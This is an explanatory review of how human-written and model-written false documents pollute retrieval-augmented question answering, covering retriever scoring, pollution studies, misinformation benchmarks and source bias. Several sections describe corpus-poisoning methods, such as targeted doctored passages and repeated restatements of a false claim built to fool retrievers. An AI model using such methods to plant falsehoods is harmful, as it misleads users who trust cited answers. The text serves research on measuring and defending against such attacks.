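# Machine-generated and human-written false documents as threats to question answering

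## How a false document reaches an answer

A retrieval-augmented system searches a collection of documents for ones that fit a question, and then a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word) writes an answer from the results. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity all work this way when they search the web. Without retrieval, a language model has only what it learned from its training text, and it tends to make up what is missing. Retrieved documents help with both problems, but if a document is false, the answer may be false too. People and language models both write false documents, and it is hard to determine whether it matters which of them wrote one, mostly because a document has to get through several stages before it can mislead anyone.

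### One question, step by step

The correct answer to the question "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?" is Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California, where the game was played on February 7, 2016. *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2021) prints a doctored version of the Wikipedia sentence that moves the game to December 7, 2015 and to the Bank of America Stadium in Denver. This paper, hereafter the SQuAD pollution study, compares false passages edited by people with false passages edited by a model. Its questions come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia passages, each with an answer that appears in the passage.

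Suppose the corpus, the collection of documents that the system searches, contains both the true passage and the doctored one. A corpus can be a company's files, an encyclopedia or much of the web, and systems usually cut it into short passages before searching it. Adding false documents to a corpus is called pollution.

The retriever is the part that ranks these passages by their fit to the question. The older method matches words. Its standard form is a scoring formula called BM25, which *MultiReQA* (2020) gives as follows for a question Q and a document D:

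$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{i}\text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

For each question word q_i, the formula counts its occurrences in the document, f(q_i, D), and weights the result by IDF, which is large for words that are rare in the corpus ("Bowl") and small for common ones ("did"). |D| is the document's length and avgdl is the average length, so the same count adds less to the score of a longer document. The settings k_1 and b control how strongly repetition and length affect the score. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a document of average length, with k_1 at 0.9, one occurrence contributes the word's IDF weight, two contribute 1.31 times that weight, ten contribute 1.74 times, and the contribution never exceeds 1.9 times. Because the formula doesn't measure truth and the doctored passage keeps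 the words that the true one shares with the question, BM25 scores the two almost alike.

Word matching fails when the question and the document use different words for the same thing. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is answered in a sentence about the "villain" Sauron. Their dense retriever turns every passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and does the same with each question when it arrives. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and ranks the passages by the total. Training on questions paired with suitable passages adjusts the vectors so that matching pairs score higher than mismatched ones. On a set of real Google queries, this method put a passage containing the answer among the top five for 65.2%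 of questions, compared with 42.9% for BM25, a word-matching method. BM25 did better on SQuAD, and Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is because the workers who wrote the questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words. A false passage made by lightly editing a real one keeps that overlap, so testing on SQuAD somewhat favors it.

The retriever passes only the top-ranked documents to the model that writes the answer. The SQuAD pollution study passed on five, and many other setups pass on 20 to 100. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out that if none of the retrieved text contains the answer, the answering model cannot recover. That was strictly true of the models of the time, which copied their answers from a passage, but a current model can also fall back on what it learned in training. The cutoff applies to false documents too, so one that ranks sixth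 has no effect on the answer if the system passes on only five.

In newer systems called agents, the model itself chooses what to search for, how often, and when it has enough. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these agents with the fixed pipeline. Retrieval by an agent has several stages, which *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) logs separately: which documents the search returned, which ones the model saw in excerpt, which it opened and which it cited. In the paper's most accurate setup, the search returned 94.7% of the documents that the questions called for, the model saw excerpts of 73.6%, and it opened or cited 58.9%. That setup used BM25, a word-matching method that is still in use, and answered 83.1% of 830 difficult research questions correctly.

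The last step is a person reading the answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) describes how question-answering products draw users away from opening several links and toward reading one synthesized answer with citations. Users who don't click through never see the false document, only what the answering model wrote from it.

### The chain of links

For a doctored passage to mislead someone, a person or a program has to write it, and it has to appear somewhere the system searches. The retriever has to rank it among the few documents passed to the answering model. The model has to answer with the passage's claim instead of the true one, and a person has to believe that answer.

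Whether a person or a model wrote a false document could matter at any of these steps. A model writes faster than a person. A retriever might score machine-style wording higher or lower than a person's, and the answering model might favor one over the other when two passages conflict. As for publication, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones, and it was 29.5% on .com addresses and 5.8% on .gov. These figures include both true and false text, but they suggest that machine-written pages are easy to publish, though less common on the most-linked sites.

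A false document's chance of reaching an answer is its chance of passing the first link, multiplied by its chance of passing the second once it has passed the first, and so on. In an invented example, the retriever returns a machine-written document for 60 questions in 100, and the answering model adopts its claim in a fifth of those cases, producing 12 wrong answers. The retriever returns a human-written document for only 30 questions in 100, but the answering model adopts its claim half the time, producing 15 wrong answers. The machine-written document would look twice as dangerous in a study of the retriever alone, but less than half as dangerous in a study of the answering model alone. Each result would be correct for its own link but would not carry over to the other.

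*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, similarly treats the corpus, the retriever and the answering model as separate points of attack. It separates them because the corpus determines what information is available, the retriever selects from it, and the answering model determines how the answer uses that selection.

### Who wrote it, and why

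People and models can each produce false documents in several ways. A person can invent a false report of Super Bowl 50 from nothing, or take a true passage and change the stadium, leaving most of the original wording in place. A model can make the same kind of change by blanking out "Santa Clara" and filling the gap with another city, or it can write the whole false report on request. A model can also get the stadium wrong when nobody asked for a falsehood, an error that researchers call a hallucination.

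A passage that a model altered in two places is still mostly human prose. If it ranks as high as one that a person altered, we learn something about small edits but little about text written entirely by a model.

Human and machine writing are also mixed outside experiments. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector over 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% for AI use, and more than two fifths of the flagged articles were mixed, with some parts that looked human and others that looked machine-made. The detector cannot show who did what in a mixed article. Of 200 flagged articles that the team checked by hand, seven disclosed the use of AI. Honest error also contributes, since articles labeled as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain hallucinated claims as those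 labeled human.

Intent is separate from authorship. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, define misinformation as false or misleading information "regardless of intent". Disinformation is the part spread deliberately to deceive. A false sentence about a stadium can read the same whether a model hallucinated it or someone planted it, and the retriever and the answering model have only the sentence to go on. Intent is visible in how many copies someone publishes and how carefully they target them.

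### Scoring the damage: exact match

Many experiments measure the harm by exact match (EM), the percentage of questions whose answer equals an accepted answer word for word. In the version that Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced, the comparison ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the only accepted answer to the Super Bowl question is "Levi's Stadium":

| The system's answer | True? | Exact match |
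|---|---|---|
| The Levi's Stadium | Yes | Yes |
| Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara | Yes | No |
| Bank of America Stadium | No | No |
| No answer found | – | No |

Four systems giving these four answers would average an EM of 25%, yet only one of the three misses repeats the false document. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024) calls the measure overly strict for this reason. The problem is worse for chatbots, which often answer in full sentences. A fall in EM after pollution shows that fewer answers match the key, but someone has to check the answers themselves to learn how many now repeat the planted falsehood.

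Papers also report such falls either in percentage points or as a fraction of the starting score, so a drop from 60% to 45% may appear as 15 percentage points or as 25%.

### Three meanings of fluency

Worries about machine-written falsehoods often rest on the claim that such text is fluent. "Fluent" has three meanings, and a text can be fluent in one sense but not the others.

In research on text generation, fluency usually means correct and natural wording. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) defines it as correct grammar and word choice, including spelling, which human raters might score on a five-point scale. Even within this field, researchers use the term loosely. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) collects definitions that include one of fluency requiring sentences that are easy to read and one of readability based on how fluent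 the text is.

Other papers measure fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) defines perplexity as the exponential of the negative average logarithm of those probabilities. If the words of a two-word text get probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A text's perplexity also depends on which model is used to measure it.

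There is good evidence that low perplexity is not the same as fluency, although *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) treats it that way. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had a model write by searching for the most probable continuation, and the output got stuck in loops. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also reports surprisingly low perplexity for looping, nonsensical output. Very high perplexity does tend to indicate gibberish, and good human prose lies somewhere in between. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human text had a perplexity of 23.69, while text that the model Mistral-7B had rewritten to sound human was far more predictable, at 9.03.

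Psychologists use "fluency" in another sense. *Illusory implications* describes processing fluency as the experienced ease of taking in or thinking about information, which can change even when the words stay the same. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people statements in black or yellow on a white background. People judged the legible statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and judged the hard-to-read ones true at chance level.

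In the strict sense, fluency means correct and natural wording, which is different from low perplexity and ease of reading. Those two also affect different stages of the process. Low perplexity could plausibly affect the retriever or the answering model, which are both statistical models of text. Ease of reading affects the person, and if that person sees only the chatbot's answer, only the answer's ease of reading matters.

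### The question in three parts

Whether authorship matters depends partly on how deceptive a single document is. A fair comparison uses two documents that make the same false claim about the same question and differ only in whether a person or a machine wrote them.

The damage also depends on the number of false documents added, in total or per question. A model could be no better than a person at writing one false passage and still do more damage, because generating a hundred more takes little extra effort.

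A false document's effect also depends on how well it fits the question. A targeted document is written to change the answer to a question that its author knows in advance. Someone who knows that people will ask where Super Bowl 50 took place will change the stadium, while someone who has to guess may change the date and leave the answer intact. People and models can both write targeted documents, so it is easy to mistake the effect of targeting for a difference between human and machine authors. The number of documents can cause the same confusion. If an experiment adds one human-written document per question and ten machine-written ones, a larger fall in exact match (EM) with the machine-written documents could come from the author, the number of documents, or both.

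## Building human-written and machine-generated false documents that can be compared

Human-written and machine-generated false documents found on the web usually differ in topic, length and purpose as well as in author, so researchers who want to measure the effect of the author make the documents themselves. They edit a true passage to make it false, write a new document around a false claim, or have a model reword a falsehood that a person wrote.

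### What has to be equal

Suppose a person and a model each write a false report of Super Bowl 50, and the model's report causes more wrong answers. Before attributing this to the model's writing, we have to rule out several other explanations.

The two reports may make different claims. If the person changed the attendance and the model changed the stadium, the model's report will do more harm in any test that asks where the game took place. The model's report may also be longer, so that it enters the corpus as several passages, each of which could reach the answering model. It may also change more facts, which can spoil the answers to more questions. The two sides may differ in targeting or in dose, the number of false documents added. Finally, one of the reports may not be false, and researchers often check this only partly.

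### Editing true passages by hand and by machine

The SQuAD pollution study had both people and a model turn true Wikipedia passages into false ones. The people were 104 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They lived in five English-speaking countries and had an approval rate of at least 90% on the site. They spent an average of five minutes on each passage. Three graduate students in computer science checked the results, and 93.75% passed.

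Each worker had to make one more edit than the number of sentences in the passage, all in different places, and at least one edit had to rewrite half a sentence or more. The edits had to contradict the original on something people would ask about, such as a time, a place, an outcome or a reason. The result had to read well and contain no obvious mistakes, such as placing New York City in California. Workers could not make trivial changes or paraphrase the original.

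The instructions work through a Super Bowl 50 passage of four sentences, which therefore needs five edits:

1. The game becomes "the 48th Super Bowl Game".
2. The San Francisco 49ers replace the Denver Broncos as the winners.
3. The date and the California stadium disappear, and the game moves to the Superdome in New Orleans as the first Super Bowl in the United States. This is the long edit.
4. "The 50th" becomes "the NFL's 48th".
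5. The league drops Roman numerals so that people will call the game the "Super Bowl of the Century", and no longer so that the logo can show a 50.

Even careful human editing falsifies only some answers. The edited passage gives a false location for the game, omits the date, and keeps the true score, 24–10. It also breaks the rule against obvious mistakes, since every Super Bowl has taken place in the United States.

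The machine edits came from BART-FG, a model with 406 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. It was trained to restore a phrase missing from a Wikipedia sentence, using the article's first sentence and the sentences before and after the gap. To make a false passage, it fills each gap with something different from the original. In the Super Bowl passage, it first changed "Santa Clara" to "Atlanta", then "California" to "Georgia". Filling the gaps one after another lets each change take account of the last, though this doesn't always work. BART-FG also produced the sentence that moves the game to the Bank of America Stadium in Denver, but that stadium is in Charlotte, North Carolina.

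Pan and colleagues list six common kinds of change. BART-FG made the first example in the table, and people made the other five:

| Kind of change | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a name, date or number | The game was on February 7, 2016 | It was on December 7, 2015 |
| Reversing a verb | A boycott may force children into more dangerous jobs | It may prevent this |
| Adding a restriction | Tesla worked every day | Tesla worked every day but Sunday |
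| Rewriting a whole sentence | A study suggests that boycotts can harm the children involved | The study found boycotting to be the best solution |
| Swapping two descriptions | One field studies a single algorithm, "the latter" asks a more general question | "Former" and "latter" change places |
| Making several changes that fit together | Eisenhower's support for the space program was modest until Sputnik | Support for MK Ultra, a secret CIA program, ended until the Cuban missile crisis |

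Both people and BART-FG often replaced names. People also often rewrote whole sentences, but BART-FG rarely did, partly because it is designed to fill in one phrase at a time.

The two sets also differ in how many edits they contain. One machine version replaced every named entity it found (names, places, dates and numbers). Another replaced three randomly chosen phrases per sentence. For the four-sentence Super Bowl passage, the human rule requires five edits, and the phrase version makes twelve. The entity version makes around twenty, based on a hand count of the names, dates and numbers in the passage. If one of those edits replaces "Super Bowl 50" itself, the passage may no longer be about that game, and a retriever could have trouble finding it.

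The choice of facts to change also matters. The workers saw only the passage, not the test questions, but they had instructions to change what people usually ask about. The phrase version chose what to change at random. If human edits spoil more answers per edit, the reason may be that people picked better targets, and a model with the same instruction might have picked them too.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CONTRAQA*, the first version of the study, measured how much text each method altered. They counted the edits needed to turn the true passage into the false one and divided by the passage's length:

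| Method | Share of the text altered |
|---|---|
| People | 19.2% |
| BART-FG, one replacement per sentence | 24.8% |
| BART-FG, two per sentence | 37.9% |
| BART-FG, three per sentence | 46.1% |
| GPT-2, continuing from the first fifth of the passage | 54.1% |

Making one replacement per sentence came closest to the human edits, but still changed more text. The amount of changed text doesn't show how much the facts changed. Swapping "former" and "latter" changes two words but reverses a whole comparison. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, changed more than half of the text, but its text often went off topic without contradicting anything.

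The revised study has 2,023 human-edited passages but 18,233 and 19,796 passages in its two machine-edited sets, nine to ten times as many. It also has 10,101 targeted documents. Comparing the full sets would therefore mix the effect of who or what edited the passages with the effect of how many there are. The 2021 version is easier to interpret on this point because it has one human and three machine versions of each of 10,026 passages, so one human version can be compared with one machine version of the same passage.

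### Four ways of using GPT-3.5

A stronger model can write whole documents instead of filling gaps. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2023), hereafter the GPT-3.5 pollution study, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write false documents for two sets of questions. One has 1,500 general questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the other has 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news from 2020.

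Three of the study's four settings start from a false answer. GPT-3.5 proposed plausible short answers in five attempts per question, and the researchers randomly chose one that matched none of the accepted answers. One question asks what minimum effectiveness of a COVID-19 vaccine would have satisfied Anthony Fauci, a US government infectious-disease expert, in June 2020. The accepted answers are 70% or 70 to 75%, and the false answer is 50%. This check is good but imperfect, because a correct answer in unexpected words would also match none of the accepted answers.

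The four settings imitate people with different purposes:

| Setting | Whom it imitates | What the model gets besides the question | Passages added for the 1,500 general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An ordinary user who asks for background and gets a mistake | Nothing | 4,100 |
| Writing to a false claim | A propagandist with a claim in mind | The false answer | 1,700 |
| Minimal revision | Someone who wants the look of a real article | The false answer and a true article by a person | 2,300 |
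| Restating the claim ten ways | Someone who wants to fool a program and doesn't care how the text looks to people | The false answer | 3,000 |

In the vaccine example, the minimal revision started from a news article about Johnson & Johnson's early trials. GPT-3.5 changed a 98% success rate to 50% and added that Fauci hoped for 50%. Most of the text is still the journalist's, so the result mixes human and machine writing. The ten restatements are a numbered list of sentences that all give the same wrong figure, and they look nothing like an article.

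The last column shows how document length affects the number of passages. Each setting produced one document per question, but the study counts passages of 100 words. An honest-error document fills 2.7 passages on average, while a document written to a false claim fills 1.1. On the news questions, documents of the second type were more than twice as long, at 2.5 passages each. A retriever therefore has more passages to find in some settings than in others.

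Documents in the honest-error setting are also false only when GPT-3.5 makes a mistake. In the vaccine example, the document says that Fauci would be satisfied with 50% and then calls 70 to 75% ideal, so it contains both the false figure and the accepted one. A small effect in this setting could mean that false documents rarely mislead the answering model, or just that many of the documents are true.

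In all four settings, the question is known in advance, so they are equal in that respect. But the GPT-3.5 pollution study has no false documents written by people, so it can show which way of using a model does the most damage, but not whether a person would have done more or less. One small test in the study compared 50 false machine-written documents with 50 human-written passages, but the human-written passages were true and came from Wikipedia, so the two sets differed in both truth and authorship.

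### Rewording human falsehoods

Researchers can hold the claim fixed by starting with a false text that a person has already written. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, took 270 false political stories, 231 false celebrity stories and 86 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation from existing collections. Seven models, ChatGPT and six open ones, paraphrased each text, rewrote it in a different style, and wrote a full news story from its opening sentences. This produced about 12,300 machine versions of the 587 originals.

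Paraphrasing comes closest to isolating authorship, since only the wording changes. The false claim also stays false, as long as the model doesn't correct anything. For the rewriting, Chen and Shu also told the models to be more convincing and to adopt a serious, calm tone, an instruction the human writers didn't have. If the rewritten versions are more deceptive, the cause could be the model or the instruction, and a skilled editor given the same instruction might have done as well. The news stories that the model continued from a few opening sentences are further from a fair comparison, because the model had to invent the rest.

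To check that the machine versions kept the meaning of the originals, Chen and Shu gave examples and turned the texts into vectors, as a dense retriever does. On a two-dimensional map of these vectors, the human and machine texts mostly overlap. This suggests the two sets cover the same subjects, but it doesn't show that each version makes the same claim as its original. Two reports that place the Super Bowl in different stadiums would also appear close together. Checking individual pairs claim by claim would be more convincing.

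The collection also deliberately excludes true stories, so a reader or program that calls everything false would get a perfect score on both the human and the machine texts. If people catch fewer of the machine versions, the reason may be that they find those particular falsehoods more believable, or that they find the machine style more believable whatever it is used to say. Distinguishing between these explanations would require true texts in both styles.

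Refusals also limit which machine-generated documents can be collected. When Chen and Shu asked ChatGPT directly for misinformation, it complied in 5% of attempts, but it complied with every request to paraphrase or rewrite a false passage. A machine-generated collection from that time therefore contains only what the model did not refuse to write, which may differ from what a person trying to deceive readers would write.

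### Generating falsehoods from a database

Starting from human falsehoods limits a collection to a few hundred claims. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* by taking facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Levi's Stadium – country – United States". To build their collection, MisBench, they replaced the object with another of the same type, which could put the stadium in Canada.

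The swap comes in three forms. A factual conflict states the wrong object. A temporal conflict adds future dates, as if the fact had changed. A semantic conflict changes the description of the subject so that the new object fits, as if there were another Levi's Stadium. The model LLaMA-3-70B then turned each false claim into a text of about 500 words and produced versions in six styles, including an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a blog post.

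MisBench is well suited to testing the effect of style because the claim is explicit, the length is roughly constant, and the same claim appears in every style. Peng and colleagues describe the collection as 10,346,712 pieces of misinformation, but that figure includes correct evidence. There are 24 texts for each of 431,113 questions, and only 18 of the 24 are meant to be false, for a total of about 7.76 million false texts.

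Not all of those 18 are certain to be false either. MisBench's relations include occupations, awards and memberships, and a person can have more than one of each. Replacing "physicist" with "chemist" in an entry on Marie Curie would produce a true statement. A claim about a future date may be impossible to check. In MisBench, an automatic check tested whether each text supported its claim, and three annotators checked whether the false texts supported their claims and contradicted the correct evidence. A text can pass both checks and still be true if the evidence mentions only one of several correct answers.

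The checks also select for fit to the question. Peng and colleagues started with 765,583 single-step claims and kept 347,892 (45%) after applying the support check and requiring a minimum similarity between text and question. If the remaining claims were compared with unfiltered human falsehoods, the filter would give the machine texts an advantage. MisBench contains no human-written set, so any such comparison needs one from another source.

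### When generated "misinformation" turns out to be true

One audit shows how badly wrong it can be to assume that such documents are false. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models write misleading stories about elections, public services, health, finance and education. One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, also scored how credible each story would seem to an average reader and whether people would share it. Of 10,794 stories, 8,201 passed.

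Two annotators then examined 150 of the stories that had passed and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading. None was verifiably false, which puts the likely share of such stories in the whole set at no more than 2.5%. The annotators agreed completely on which stories were problematic, but they often disagreed on whether a story was true or just unverifiable, so the split between those two groups is rough. All eight misleading stories came from a single invented statistic that the researchers' own setup had introduced.

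The judge had assessed only whether a story seemed credible and likely to spread, not whether it was true, and true stories do well on both criteria. It also preferred news-like reports to messages that tell the reader to do something. Nearly half of the accepted stories (47.6%) warn about a deception without addressing the reader. In one of these, the model was instructed to write something misleading but produced sound advice, reporting that criminals use misspelled bank addresses to steal passwords.

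This affects what a comparison with human falsehoods can show. Kanaan and colleagues also collected 490 false claims from fact-checking sites and 466 credible news items, and had models rate the credibility of all the texts on a seven-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B rated the credible news 2.18 points above the fact-checked falsehoods, but genuine information only 0.38 points above the generated stories. For Gemma-2-27B, the gaps were 2.09 and 0.61. If the label "misinformation" is taken at face value, these results would suggest that machine-written falsehoods are far harder to spot.

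But a model *should* rate a true story about as highly as other true information. In the audit, 24% of the stories were unverifiable or misleading. If Llama rated the true stories like genuine information and marked down that 24% by the full 2.18 points, the average gap would be roughly 0.52 points. The same calculation for Gemma gives 0.50. The measured gaps of 0.38 and 0.61 are close to these figures, so the content of the stories could explain most of the difference, without the machine being especially good at deception. The calculation assumes that models rate an unverifiable story as low as a proven falsehood, which may not be right.

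The human-written documents are also a selected sample. Fact-checkers call a claim false only when they can show that it is, and models may have seen these claims in training together with the debunking. Kanaan and colleagues therefore describe the result as a difference between two sets of documents and do not conclude that generated text is inherently more deceptive.

The audit covers only one method of generation, so its results don't apply directly to the other collections. The Wikipedia edits contradict a known passage, and the paraphrases start from claims already judged false. GPT-3.5's unintended errors are more susceptible to the problem because they weren't generated from a specific false claim.

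For a later experiment, Kanaan and colleagues took more care. They built 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, mostly from fictional organizations, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same organization. Two of the researchers then labeled a random 50 and, after settling their disagreements, counted 48 as false, above the 90% threshold set in advance. Outside annotators would have been better, but the check rightly tests whether the notices are false. The legitimate notices also make it possible to distinguish an ability to spot false notices from suspicion of all notices.

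### A checklist for comparisons of human and machine falsehoods

- **Is it the same claim?** Each human document should have a machine counterpart that gives the same wrong answer to the same question. Similar topics or overlapping vectors aren't enough.
- **Who checked that it is false?** Look for people who examined a sample of *both* sets against outside evidence and could answer "true" or "unverifiable". A high credibility score is no substitute.
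- **Did both authors get the same instructions?** If the model had to be convincing, the person should have had to be convincing too, with enough time to try.
- **What did each author know?** Both or neither should have seen the question, the accepted answer and the true passage.
- **How many facts changed, and which ones?** The share of altered text is a useful start, but someone should count the facts and note whether the changes affect the answer.
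- **How long are the documents after splitting?** One document per question can still mean one passage from a person and three from a model.
- **How many documents are there?** The corpus should receive equal numbers from each author, in total and per question.
- **What did the researchers throw away?** Refusals, failed quality checks and similarity filters all change a set, so the same filters should apply to both.
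- **How much of the machine text is human prose?** Results for small edits may not hold for whole documents.
- **Are there true documents by both authors?** Without them, a preference for machine-written falsehoods could be a preference for machine-written text in general.

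## Testing whether search favours machine-written text

If a retriever ranked all machine-written text higher, it would rank machine-written falsehoods higher too. Researchers have mostly tested for this with ordinary, truthful documents, using a human-written and a machine-written version of each. They use the term "source bias" for a tendency to rank the machine-written version higher.

### One passage in two versions

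Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) devised the standard test in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They used two collections of human-written text. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of research papers and 300 scientific claims used as searches. NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 questions that people asked Google. They had Llama 2 rewrite both collections, and ChatGPT rewrite SciFact, with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text" for each passage. In a passage on genetics, "may occur alternatively at a given site" became "can exist alternatively at a specific location". They then put both versions of every passage into one corpus, ran the searches and recorded which version ranked higher.

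The model saw only the passage, so it could not tailor its text to the search query. The two versions also need to mean the same thing, and there is decent evidence that they do. Annotators compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was machine-written, and judged the two equally relevant to the query in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs. The annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, so an outside check would have been better.

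Rewriting also left the passages about as easy to find. The dense retriever Contriever ranked a relevant SciFact passage first in 54.0% of searches when the corpus held only human versions and in 55.7% when it held only machine versions. A preference between the two can therefore show up only when both are in the same corpus.

### Scoring the competition

The usual score for a ranking is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It gives credit for each relevant passage near the top of the list, and less credit the further down the passage is:

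$$\text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{rel}_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible ranking}}$$

k is the number of top results scored, and rel_i is 1 if the passage in place i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If only one passage is relevant, the search scores 1 when that passage is in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.39 in fifth. Papers usually average the score over all searches and multiply by 100.

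For the paired test, Dai and colleagues calculate NDCG twice from the same ranking, once counting only the human versions as relevant and once counting only the machine versions. If the machine version of the right passage ranks first and the human version ranks third, the machine text gets an NDCG@3 of 1 and the human text gets 0.5.

They then express the gap as a percentage of the average of the two scores:

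$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}-\text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}}{\tfrac12\left(\text{NDCG}_{\text{human}}+\text{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}\right)}\times100\%$$

A negative Relative Δ means that the machine versions rank higher. For example, Contriever was trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant, and then tested on SciFact. Its NDCG@1, the percentage of searches in which a relevant passage comes first, was 24.0 for human text and 31.0 for machine text. Of the 300 searches, the human version came first in 72, the machine version in 93, and some other passage in 135. The difference is −7.0 and the average is 27.5, so Relative Δ is −25.5%.

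Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, print the formula without the ½, which would give −12.7% for the same case. But their tables use the original version, since one result is −117.2% and the formula as printed cannot go below −100%.

Relative Δ can exaggerate small differences when a retriever rarely finds the right passage. In Xion and Nejdl's tests on SciFact, one retriever put the human version first in 9 searches and the machine version first in 20, a gap of 11 searches and a Relative Δ of −75.9%. Another retriever put the human version first in 78 searches and the machine version first in 98, a larger gap of 20 searches but a Relative Δ of only −22.7%.

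The gap also shrinks as more of the top results are counted. For Contriever on SciFact, Relative Δ goes from −25.5% for first place to −9.0% for the top three and −5.5% for the top five. A system that passes five or more passages to the answering model will often include both versions, so source bias matters less to it than to a system that passes only one or two.

### Dense retrievers and word matching

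Dai and colleagues tested four dense retrievers, and all four ranked Llama 2's rewrites above the human-written originals. For the top rank, Relative Δ ranged from −25.5% to −47.0% on SciFact and from −7.1% to −51.8% on NQ320K. ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact had a similar advantage, between −22.1% and −32.8%. With nine other rewriting instructions, such as "simplify" or "condense", the machine versions ranked higher in 35 of 36 cases and tied in the other.

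BM25, which matches words, instead ranked the human versions higher, with a Relative Δ of +23.9% on SciFact and +16.5% on NQ320K, though it ranked human text and ChatGPT's versions of SciFact evenly. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because people wrote the searches, so human passages are more likely to share their vocabulary. Rewriting a passage can remove a word that the search contains.

But many systems use BM25 only to find the top 100 passages, and a slower neural model called a re-ranker then puts them in order. When Dai and colleagues added the re-ranker monoT5 to BM25, the result on SciFact went from +23.9% to −67.3%. The machine version now came first in 39.7% of searches and the human version in 19.7%. A system that uses BM25 can therefore still have source bias.

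### The perplexity hypothesis

Dai and colleagues noticed that the machine versions had lower perplexity than the human ones. Dense retrievers are language models with further training, so they might score predictable wording as more relevant than it is. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, set out to show that this causes source bias.

Wang and colleagues first had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At low temperatures, the model mostly picks the most likely words, and perplexity falls. A dense retriever called ANCE gave the low-temperature versions higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. However, the researchers apparently calculated it from the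 averages for each temperature. Averaging removes the differences between individual documents, so a tiny effect can produce a correlation close to −1.

Their other test estimates how much a retriever's score changes when perplexity changes. Simply comparing documents with high and low perplexity would not work, because a research paper is less predictable than a chat for reasons that have to do with its content. Wang and colleagues instead use only the part of perplexity that comes from who wrote the document. In its standard form, with two kinds of author, the method comes down to a ratio:

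$$\text{effect of perplexity}=\frac{\text{average score}_{\text{machine}}-\text{average score}_{\text{human}}}{\text{average perplexity}_{\text{machine}}-\text{average perplexity}_{\text{human}}}$$

If machine versions scored 0.6 points higher and had a perplexity 2 points lower, for example, the estimated effect would be −0.3 per point of perplexity. Wang and colleagues applied the method to six retrievers on three collections. The estimate was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 cases. It was positive in two others, but not significantly.

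This method is weak because it attributes the entire gap in scores to perplexity. If the retriever gave the machine versions those 0.6 points for being shorter or more formal, the result would still be −0.3. The method is valid only if authorship affects the score through perplexity alone, which is most of what the hypothesis claims. The estimates are consistent with the hypothesis, but also with many others.

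Xion and Nejdl tested whether low perplexity drives the ranking in individual pairs. For each search, they checked whether the version with the lower perplexity also had the higher relevance score. They measured perplexity with the retriever's own network, since text predictable to one model may be less so to another. If low perplexity drove the ranking, the lower-perplexity version should score higher in far more than half of pairs. It did so in about 50% of pairs, and often fewer. On SciFact, the figure was 42.2% for Contriever and 46.1% for the Contriever model trained on MS MARCO, even though the latter ranks machine text higher overall.

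This is good evidence against the hypothesis, with one reservation. A retriever doesn't predict words, so Xion and Nejdl attached the word-predicting part of BERT, an older language model. That part was trained with the original BERT, and it may predict words poorly when attached to a network that further training has changed.

### Before and after supervised training

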